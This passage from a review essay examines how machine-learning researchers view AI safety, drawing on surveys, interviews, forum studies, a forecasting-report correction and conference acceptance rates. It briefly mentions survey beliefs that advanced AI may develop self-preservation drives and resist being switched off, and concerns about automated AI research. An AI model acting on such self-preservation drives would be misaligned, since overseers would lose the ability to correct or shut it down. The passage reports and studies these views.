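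The pattern may be due to chance, though, because only about 14 respondents worked in industry. Answers to most statements varied by more than a full point from person to person, so an average over 14 people could easily be off by 0.3. Industry differs from academia by 0.30 on the first of these statements and 0.43 on the second. The 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated is too large to dismiss as chance, even with seven safety researchers, but it is the least surprising result in the table, since people who thought the risks overstated would rarely have chosen to work in safety.

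The table also shows that a single answer reveals little about a respondent's views. Since 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought these risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They may think that the risks deserve professional attention but that the people publicizing them exaggerate.

Field interprets the answers as showing two world views. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect future systems to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Preferences about AGI fit the same division. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared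 with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

The evidence shows clusters of statements, however, not two camps of people. Field drew a link between two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so someone could easily expect AI to develop goals and still trust the off switch. The correlations also don't show which belief comes first. Someone might want AGI soon because it seems controllable, but wanting it soon might also lead them to see it that way.

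### What changed researchers' minds

Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees at the end of July 2022, five to six months after their conversations, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Gates asked for a yes or no on whether the interview had a lasting effect, but not which way the person's beliefs had moved, so a yes doesn't necessarily mean that someone was persuaded. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later, while others may have found the subject more interesting than they expected.

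It is hard to say how much the interview itself caused, because Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who talked for an hour about something else, and several months of AI news had passed between the interview and the follow-up. Gates also suspects that being friendly, well informed and attached to a prestigious university helped. An interviewee who liked Gates might have said yes partly out of politeness. But those who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49). This is some evidence that the later answers were sincere, although politeness could also explain both answers.

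Gates asked 55 of the interviewees about working on alignment themselves. Thirteen were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the thirteen said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive. Those who declined often said alignment was not their problem, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems.

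These numbers probably overstate interest, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen. Among those who answered both questions, accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to interest. About 32% of those who accepted it were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of the others. None of the 12 people who later did something new at work had expressed interest during the interview. Gates suspects that many thought the question was about whether they were free to start an alignment project close to their existing research.

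Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tested written and recorded introductions to the subject. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), they recruited about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and a third large conference, ICLR. Each author rated eight pieces from 1 to 7 for how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

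Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* was the favourite. Gates's talk about the 97 interviews came next, closely followed by Sam Bowman's essay urging fellow language researchers to engage with AI safety. John Schulman's replies to common arguments about alignment and an essay by Stuart Russell came in the middle. The pieces ranked below them were Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. The table gives each piece's rank on the three questions, using a range for pieces that Gates and Burns treated as tied.

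| Piece by | Place in the reading order | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 7 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 2 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 8 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 1 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6 | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 5 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 4 | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical pieces by and for people like themselves. The written comments support this. Participants asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular among people already worried about AI, so advocates had probably been recommending some of the wrong pieces.

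The ranking supports the conclusion less clearly. Gates came second despite not being a machine learning researcher, while Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, came sixth. The small sample also makes neighbouring ranks unreliable. For liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

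Since the same people rated every piece, differences between the ratings can't come from differences between readers. But everyone read the pieces in the same order and saw the authors' names. Carlsmith's talk was the first to argue at length that advanced AI is a serious risk, which may have lowered its ratings. Tiredness can't fully explain the ratings, because the piece read seventh ranked second. A study would have to shuffle the order and swap the names to show whether researchers objected to the philosophy or to its author.

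Popularity is also a poor measure of persuasion. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment, and readers can more easily agree with essays that claim little. Gates's talk dealt directly with alignment and existential risk and still did well, so researchers are evidently willing to hear about the subject. But Gates and Burns did not ask whether any piece had changed the reader's mind.

Field assigned the readings at random, so his is the only one of these studies with a proper control group. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read one short passage and rated them again. One group read a warning by Russell, another read one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third read one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control group read a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

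Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Which passage they read made little difference, though they found Russell's the most convincing. Each group had only about 22 of the 87 people who continued past the reading, so Field could not have detected anything smaller than a fairly large effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. His experiment is good evidence that a short reading does not transform expert opinion, but it did not test the effect of a long conversation or a course.

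### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the safety literature more than from disagreement with it. If so, advocates mainly need to teach sceptics what the literature says; otherwise, they need better arguments or may have to accept some of the sceptics' objections.

He first reports how well respondents said they knew four safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", and four machine learning terms. At least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, although the abstract incorrectly gives the figure as only 21%. That 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known it a little, since the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

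A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Some of them must have been among the 63% who knew little or nothing of the term. Gaps in machine learning vocabulary were common too. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model.

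People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some other comparisons look stronger. Among the roughly one quarter of the sample familiar with the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is just a few people.

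Safety researchers alone could have produced much of the correlation. If they rated their own knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than other respondents rated theirs, and knowledge made no difference among the others, the whole sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.15, because safety researchers so firmly deny that the risks are overstated. They know the literature through their work, which many of them chose because they were already worried.

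The same thing can happen less visibly among other researchers. Researchers who start to worry about AI will probably read about it, so concern can cause familiarity. Or both can come from another belief, such as that AGI will arrive soon, which makes the subject more alarming and worth reading about.

Self-selection into the survey could create a correlation between knowing the safety arguments and being less sceptical, even if none existed among researchers in general. Suppose a survey invites 200 people who know the arguments and 200 who don't, and half of each group is sceptical. One in ten replies, except among informed sceptics, who are tired of the subject and reply at a rate of one in twenty. The survey then receives answers from 10 worried and 5 sceptical people who know the arguments, and from 10 of each who don't. Sceptics make up 33% of the informed respondents and 50% of the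 others, although they were equally common in the two groups invited.

The Gates interviews allow a partial check, because the invitation did not reveal the subject. Of the researchers interviewed, 41% had heard of AI alignment. Among the roughly 56 who had not, 30 (a little over half) accepted the alignment argument when Gates explained it, compared with a little over 60% of those who had. Gates found a similarly weak but fairly consistent relationship across several measures.

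Unfamiliarity probably explains some scepticism, particularly among people who know the arguments only from films and headlines, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. Some of Field's respondents sounded more weary than uninformed. One dismissed a passage as having "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A convincing test would randomly assign researchers to several hours of teaching on safety or on another subject, then compare their views months later.

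### Sceptics who know the arguments

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had all already thought about the danger of recursive self-improvement, and the "intelligence explosion" that might follow if each generation of AI built a better one faster than the last. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations.

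Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them thought it would make the other dangers of advanced AI worse, because those dangers would arrive sooner and regulators and safety researchers would have less time to respond. Six worried that the first company or country to automate research could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

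The interviews do not measure how many AI researchers agree. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It invited 182 people, and those with nothing to say about the subject had little reason to accept. The interviewers also discussed this risk at length before asking how it compared with others, so it would have been fresh in participants' minds.

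The academics were more doubtful than the frontier company staff about explosive growth. Staff mostly saw a fairly clear path from better coding tools to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of having original ideas. One PhD student thought the language models of 2025 could not produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

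The team sought out all of these academics because they were close to the subject, and several had published on it or presented at workshops about it. Unfamiliarity with the basic idea therefore probably doesn't explain their doubts. But they may have lacked experience that company staff had. A former frontier company researcher attributed the staff's confidence to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", having watched earlier predictions of failure turn out false.

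Interviewees offered several other explanations. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one student said that anybody who raises an intelligence explosion in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers may leave universities to join frontier companies, which would separate the two groups even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. Interviews at a single point in time can't distinguish between these causes, but following the same people as they move between universities and companies would help.

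Although the interviewees agreed about the danger, they were divided on "red lines", thresholds in automated AI research that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Even supporters saw difficulties. A precise threshold, such as a test score, may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be a nightmare. Others feared that governments would set the limit too early and block useful work, or too late to matter. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

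## How safety proposals are argued over on technical forums

Much of the criticism of ambitious safety work appears only on forums, where people can raise whatever objections they like instead of answering the questions a researcher chose for an interview or survey. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly papers develop a systematic case against existential risk from AI, so readers have to look for one in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media.

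Practitioners argue about safety on several sites. Hacker News is a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Reddit has thousands of communities, including one for machine learning. X, formerly Twitter, reaches the widest audience. LessWrong, founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hosts long essays, and the Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for alignment research.

No published study appears to have counted how many objections to safety proposals on these sites are technical, how many attack safety advocates' motives and how many complain of hype. Researchers have instead sorted posts by topic, mood or type of risk, so there are no reliable percentages for practitioners. Anyone could support almost any figure by choosing which threads to cite.

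### What researchers have counted

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, the most detailed study of a single site, covers 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers defined two categories of risk and wrote 32 example sentences for each. "Abstract" risk meant future catastrophes, such as an AI turning the planet into paperclips, and "tangible" risk meant misuse of current systems, such as getting a chatbot to help write malware. Software put each post in the category whose examples the post resembled more. Three people also classified 40 of the posts, and the software matched their joint verdict 85% of the time, slightly more often than they had agreed with each other.

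The tangible share rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. Even on a site known for thought experiments, discussion moved towards what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach once people had a capable system to examine. But posts were categorised by topic, not by the side they took, so a post would count as abstract whether it defended the paperclip scenario or called it absurd.

The largest study of Twitter has the same limitation. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 1.39 million tweets about AI from 2018 to April 2023. They used only verified accounts, which for most of that period belonged largely to organisations and public figures, so the sample probably includes few ordinary engineers. Their software found clusters of related words, including one around "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out" that they labelled "existential risk".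 The cluster shows that people discussed existential risk, but not whether they believed in it.

Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, including data scientists and software engineers whom surveys of authors would mostly miss. They identified a debate over whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, which resembles Field's division between controllable tools and uncontrollable agents. An interviewee they call Edward described AI as a collection of methods with no moral component, which could be used equally well to track dissidents or monitor whales. Someone who thinks this way would probably rather regulate users than study the goals of machines. The team recruited through LinkedIn events and did not seek a representative sample, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common this view is.

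Most research on Reddit describes what people talk about. Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, mapped the topics of 26 AI communities up to early 2023. *What Does Reddit Actually Talk About When It Discusses AI Safety?* grouped posts from early 2026 and found job losses, European regulation and distrust of chatbots alongside existential risk. Its author asks whether anybody is doing this more rigorously. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied the community r/AIDangers, but looked for users' distress. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) comes closer to studying a safety proposal, since it compares how two communities discussed human oversight of AI agents. However, both communities became active on 30 January 2026,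 and data collection ended on 6 February.

Researchers studying Hacker News have mainly measured the mood of its discussions. Outerbounds' *350M Tokens Don't Lie* used a language model to score how positive or negative discussions of various topics were between 2020 and mid-2023. Such a score can't distinguish anger that a safety plan goes too far from anger that it doesn't go far enough.

The closest available count comes from newspaper readers. In 2026 the LessWrong user gabrielrecc used the language model Claude Fable to sort 199 reader comments on a *New York Times* essay by Nate Soares, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The model gave each comment one theme and added up the votes. About a fifth of the comments fell under five sceptical themes.

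| Theme (shortened) | Comments | Share of comments | Share of upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not an "agent", and talk of doom misleads | 16 | 8% | 5% |
| A global stop is impossible | 11 | 6% | 3% |
| The alarm is marketing | 8 | 4% | 3% |
| The incidents are real, but don't point to extinction | 4 | 2% | 1% |
| The threat is overblown | 4 | 2% | 0.3% |

One person who replied to gabrielrecc was surprised, because they constantly saw the "not an agent" and "marketing" objections on Reddit and Hacker News and heard them from colleagues. Programmers may well raise these objections more often than *New York Times* readers do. But the person admitted that a filter they hadn't noticed might have skewed their impression, which is why it is better to count comments than to rely on memory.

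*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses a more careful method, though it studies named speakers instead of forum users. It breaks each argument into a chain of premises and a conclusion, then counts how many speakers raise each theme. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay AI safety, and two argued that fiction and culture condition people to fear AI. Only one attributed talk of existential risk to status anxiety, and only one compared it to a new religion. Researchers could apply the same method to a random sample of machine learning threads.

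### Who writes, who votes and who they are

Such a count would still measure comments rather than people, so frequent commenters would count more. *Relating IS Developers' Attitudes to Engagement* (2021) examined a software project in which 474 contributors wrote 117,101 messages. One person wrote 5,403 of them, about 22 times the average. The LessWrong data contain 12,768 comments by 1,622 people, an average of about eight each, but a small group could have written most of them. Counting each commenter once would reduce this problem but would still omit everyone who reads without writing.

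Votes capture the reactions of some readers who never comment, but they are hard to interpret because a higher score can reflect more voters rather than greater approval. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) compared Reddit posts for and against new data centres. A randomly chosen post against them would have a higher score than a randomly chosen post in favour about four times in five. The opposing posts attracted more voters, but the proportion of votes that were upvotes did not differ significantly between the sides.

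Hacker News seems to reward criticism in a similar way. Dubach found in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* that negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. Since nearly 65% of posts were negative, the rest must have averaged about 14. Dubach notes that negativity may attract attention, or controversial subjects may attract both negativity and attention. A highly ranked attack on a safety proposal is therefore weak evidence that most readers agree with the attack. An essay attacking belief in superintelligence once got more than 800 points on the site, but according to a LessWrong reader, the comments were mostly critical of the essay.

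On LessWrong, users with more "karma", the points earned from others' votes, have stronger votes, and moderators review every newcomer's first contribution. These rules probably keep out abuse, but they also give established members more say over which criticism others see. Someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to stay long enough to gain much influence.

The largest gap in forum evidence about practitioners is the lack of reliable information on commenters' professions. *Disentangling Threads* (2026) reports that researchers who tried out a tool for analysing forums worried that they could not tell whether a commenter who sounded expert was one. A confident comment about training neural networks may come from an engineer at a frontier company, a student or a language model.

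Some studies have found partial ways to identify users' occupations. *Tweeting AI* (2017) separated experts from other Twitter users and found academics less positive about AI than students and industry professionals. *AI as a threat?* (2025) used 72 Reddit communities for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters, although outsiders can post in them too. In LessWrong's 2023 user survey, 56.5% of respondents worked in computing, but only 558 people answered, and computing includes many jobs besides machine learning.

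Forums are much better evidence of which arguments exist than of how many practitioners accept them. A reader can check an argument without knowing who made it, as a dispute in November 2025 showed.

### A criticism that changed a report

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its experts include economists and policy specialists, and fewer than half are computer scientists or work in the AI industry. The dispute was over a forecast of AI progress, which affects how urgent a safety proposal seems but not whether it would work.

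One of the report's 18 questions described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a working day. In the rapid one, it outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues initially presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

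*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI risk is common. Bouchard first objected that even the survey's slow scenario involved a lot of progress and that respondents had no lower option. Connacher Murphy replied three days later that the words "best matching" covered anything slower. Murphy agreed that the report should have included those words when presenting the results and promised to add them, but still defended calling the percentages probabilities.

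Bouchard's second objection was that the probability of an event can differ from the share of experts predicted to say it has happened. Suppose a volcanologist thinks there is a 30% chance that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull will erupt by 2050, and you ask her what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted. She expects almost all of them to say yes if it erupts and almost none if it doesn't. Since she thinks the volcano is more likely not to erupt, her best single guess is close to 0%. Election forecasts involve the same distinction, because a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

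The institute asked the question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was "rapid", which could leave no objective answer to score forecasts against. The panel's own later verdict provides one, so the institute can reward accuracy. It penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by how likely each is. For the volcano, this is 30% of 100 plus 70% of 0, or 30. An expert who does this calculation and expects later panellists to be unanimous will give a number equal to her probability.

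Panellists probably won't all agree on something as vague as rapid progress. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share who will choose it if it doesn't. The best answer is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so very different beliefs can lead to the same answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid (*b*) | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% (*p*) |
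|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and its forum announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another user, titotal, with convincing the institute that the original wording was a mistake.

The correction changed the description of only one result, and Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, said the point had no large effect on the overall findings. The correction may also be incomplete. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one panellist later said he had answered as though it asked for his own probability. If many others did the same, the 23% mixes two different quantities, and neither the original description nor the corrected one is right.

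The complaint about the slow scenario remained unresolved. Murphy said some panellists thought the world had already reached it, while Bouchard considered it close to AGI. The scenario looks less ambitious than it did in 2025, given the progress Todd describes, but it could still have pushed respondents towards higher answers. The institute could test this by giving some panellists a version in which AI hardly improves.

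Votes were a poor guide to the merits of the criticism. Soon after the post appeared, a reader asked why it was getting significant downvotes. Another asked people not to downvote it merely for being a little abrasive and disagreeing with the community's consensus. The criticism succeeded because anyone could compare the published question with the published summary, and because someone who had worked on the report joined the discussion.

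### A dispute that stayed open

Commenters had no text they could consult to settle a disagreement under *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a 2022 essay by the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside. Hendrycks and Woodside told safety advocates that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" among machine learning researchers, although "safety" was becoming more respectable through its association with reliability. They also wrote that researchers often derided discussions of superintelligence as science fiction.

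A reader cited the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers called Russell's alignment problem important. They asked whether the essay was wrong, or whether respondents had just tended to agree with whatever was in the survey.

Woodside answered that the sentence rested mainly on Hendrycks's years of experience in the field, and that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or those who work in it. Woodside added that agreeing an argument points at an important problem is different from wanting people to work on existential risk now. In the same survey, more than 60% had rated Russell's problem a low current priority. Hendrycks's experience was more recent than the survey, but Woodside did not think it was good evidence of what a repeat survey would find.

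When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, Woodside's distinction held up, since most respondents called the problem important but did not generally treat it as a current priority. This doesn't establish whether "safety" was a toxic word, because a researcher can tick "very important" on an anonymous form and leave the word out of a job application. The student who told Field and colleagues that bringing up an intelligence explosion in academia risked derision described this kind of pressure, but one student's account can't show how common it is.

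An experiment could test the claim by showing researchers the same project description, labelled "AI safety" for half of them and "reliability" for the rest, and asking whether they would fund the project or hire its author. Records of decisions that affect careers, such as public peer reviews, would also be better evidence than more people sharing their impressions.

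## How conference reviewers treat safety papers

A paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR can help a researcher win a job or a grant, so conference reviewers have more power over safety research than people who vote on forum posts. Most reviewers publish at the same conferences, so their decisions are evidence of how published researchers, rather than working engineers, judge safety papers.

### From submission to decision

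*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the review process at NeurIPS 2021, which is typical. Authors submit a paper without their names. Three or more reviewers, also anonymous, each write a report and give a score. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and the reviewers then discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reports and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs try to keep standards consistent, and the program chairs who run the conference decide which papers to accept.

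Area chairs consider reviewers' scores but aren't bound by them. On the scale ICLR used from 2023 to 2025, 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it and 8 a clear accept. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. The conference accepted 30% of those with an average near 5, 48% near 5.5 and 74% near 6.

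Rebuttals rarely hurt a paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that reviewers in 2025 raised 30% of their first-round ratings and lowered only 1.5%, excluding withdrawn papers. About three papers in ten had one review well below the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the low reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer didn't. One reviewer who won't raise a low score may therefore be enough to get a safety paper rejected, although reviewers may also raise their scores more often for better papers.

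ICLR publishes its full review record, including the rejected submissions that *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) draws on. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in, and few do. For NeurIPS 2024, Xu and colleagues found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. ICML's public record omits rejected papers that their authors withdrew. Outsiders can therefore properly compare acceptance rates between subjects only at ICLR.

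### How much of a decision is chance

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it gets. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment without telling the committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer and colleagues reported the second.

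| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 18% | 15% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the committees' average acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but different reviewers would still have changed about half of the accepted list. A typical rejected paper had roughly a one-in-seven chance of acceptance by the other committee, so a safety researcher can't conclude much from one rejection.

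Discussion didn't bring the 2021 committees much closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before it and 0.586 afterwards.

Cortes and Lawrence traced most of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a judgement of the paper that all its reviewers share (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general strictness (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After correcting for strictness, about half of the remaining variation in scores (1.27 out of 2.55) came from personal opinion.

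The model treats the shared part as the paper's quality, but it could include a shared prejudice. If nearly every reviewer disliked philosophical arguments about future AI, both committees would reject a paper that made one, and this would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence make the general point that consistent decisions need not be correct, and add that some variation may protect a type of paper from constant discrimination. The experiments measure the effect of luck on safety papers but can't detect a bias the whole field shares.

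Luck may matter more now that the conferences are larger. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers in 2023 and 40,458 for its 2027 conference. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the selection using each year's first-round scores. In the simulation, ICLR rejected about one in eight of the best tenth of papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027. The best tenth are those that would rank highest if many independent reviewers read them. Much of the recent increase came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

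### Acceptance rates by subject

Chance matters less in a comparison of hundreds of papers, because lucky and unlucky decisions partly cancel out. But an acceptance rate also depends on which papers count as submissions. In its retrospective on the year's reviews, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%. Leaving out papers that never received a full set of reviews raises the rate to 28.5%. Leaving out all withdrawn papers raises it to 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

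The table counts all valid submissions. The 2025 ICLR totals come from ICLR's *Fact Sheet*, the ICLR scores from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), and the NeurIPS totals from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% | 5.12 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | 4.21 |
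| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | – |

The fall in ICLR's mean score doesn't show that papers got worse, because the scoring also changed. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) describes how the conference changed its scale from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 to the even numbers from 0 to 10. ICLR also reset the 2026 scores to their pre-rebuttal values after somebody leaked reviewers' identities and some reviewers came under pressure to change their scores.

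ICLR asks authors to choose one of 21 subject areas, which in 2025 included "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". No one appears to have published this area's acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026, although anyone could calculate it from ICLR's records.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 ICLR 2024 papers under that year's label for the area, "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 31%, about 166 would have got in, though chance alone could easily have put the number anywhere from 145 to 187. Xu and colleagues report that this label was one of three with the most extreme disadvantages. They also warn that ICLR used all three labels only in 2024 and that unclear definitions may explain part of the result.

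For 2026, Xu and colleagues give paper counts and acceptance rates for narrower topics, which they identified by running software on titles and abstracts. Two of these overlap with safety. "Hallucination mitigation" covers work to stop models inventing facts, and "LLM-as-judge" covers the use of one language model to assess another's answers, as in some forms of scalable oversight. The last column shows how many papers on each topic ICLR would have accepted at its overall rate of 28.5%.

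| ICLR 2026 topic | Papers | Accepted | Rate | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-judge | 230 | 67 | 29.1% | 66 |
| Hallucination mitigation | 108 | 31 | 28.7% | 31 |
| Language model agents | 318 | 83 | 26.1% | 91 |
| Graph neural networks | 444 | 88 | 19.8% | 127 |

Papers on the two topics closest to safety did almost exactly as well as the average paper. In 2025 they had done better, with ICLR accepting 46 of 111 (41%), compared with the 36 expected at its overall rate. Reviewers evidently don't penalize work on known faults in current products, but we can infer little from this about how they treat ambitious proposals. Xu and colleagues also selected both topics because they were growing quickly, and fast-growing topics generally had higher acceptance rates.

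### Why a gap would not prove bias

Suppose ICLR accepted 22% of papers in its safety area and 28.5% of all papers. Reviewers could be hostile to safety, the safety papers could be weaker, or both. A fast-growing subject attracts newcomers, some of whom don't know its literature well. Xu and colleagues found no link between an area's growth and a fall in its acceptance rate, but their test couldn't measure the quality of the new papers.

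Comparing papers with equal scores doesn't settle the matter either. Among ICLR 2026 papers with an average score near 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. An area chair might have accepted more papers from one topic because of prejudice, because that topic's reviewers were known to score harshly, or because the written reports contained information that the scores didn't reflect.

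Reviews also depend on whether suitable reviewers are available. An argument about future AI may go to someone who usually judges whether a new training method beats an old one, and who then looks for a comparison the paper was never meant to contain. Xu and colleagues cite ACL, a conference on language technology, where organisers matched reviewers to types of contribution in 2023 and an earlier disadvantage for papers outside the mainstream did not persist. Better matching might help safety papers even if reviewers' views on safety stay the same.

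Excluding withdrawn papers can change which of two areas has the higher acceptance rate. Suppose each area receives 100 submissions, and one has 30 acceptances and 10 withdrawals while the other has 27 acceptances and 40 withdrawals. The first has the higher rate among all submissions (30% against 27%), but the second has the higher rate among papers that reached a decision (45% against 33%). Authors mostly withdraw after low scores, so excluding withdrawn papers favors areas where authors withdraw more readily.

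ICLR's area also mixes several subjects, so its acceptance rate can hide large differences between them. For example, if reviewers accepted 36% of 200 alignment papers and 24% of 300 papers on fairness and privacy, the area's rate would be 28.8%, almost the same as the conference's. ICLR puts interpretability in a separate area, while NeurIPS groups it with safety, fairness and privacy in the list that *InnoEval* (2026) reproduces. A paper on reverse engineering neural networks could therefore count as a safety paper at NeurIPS but not at ICLR.

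Even a real gap may not last. ICLR's acceptance rate for research on graphs and geometry was 4.9 percentage points above the average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026. That drop alone doesn't show that reviewers became hostile to the field. Showing bias against alignment would require several years of data, a separate alignment category and some independent measure of quality.

### Objections to papers that argue

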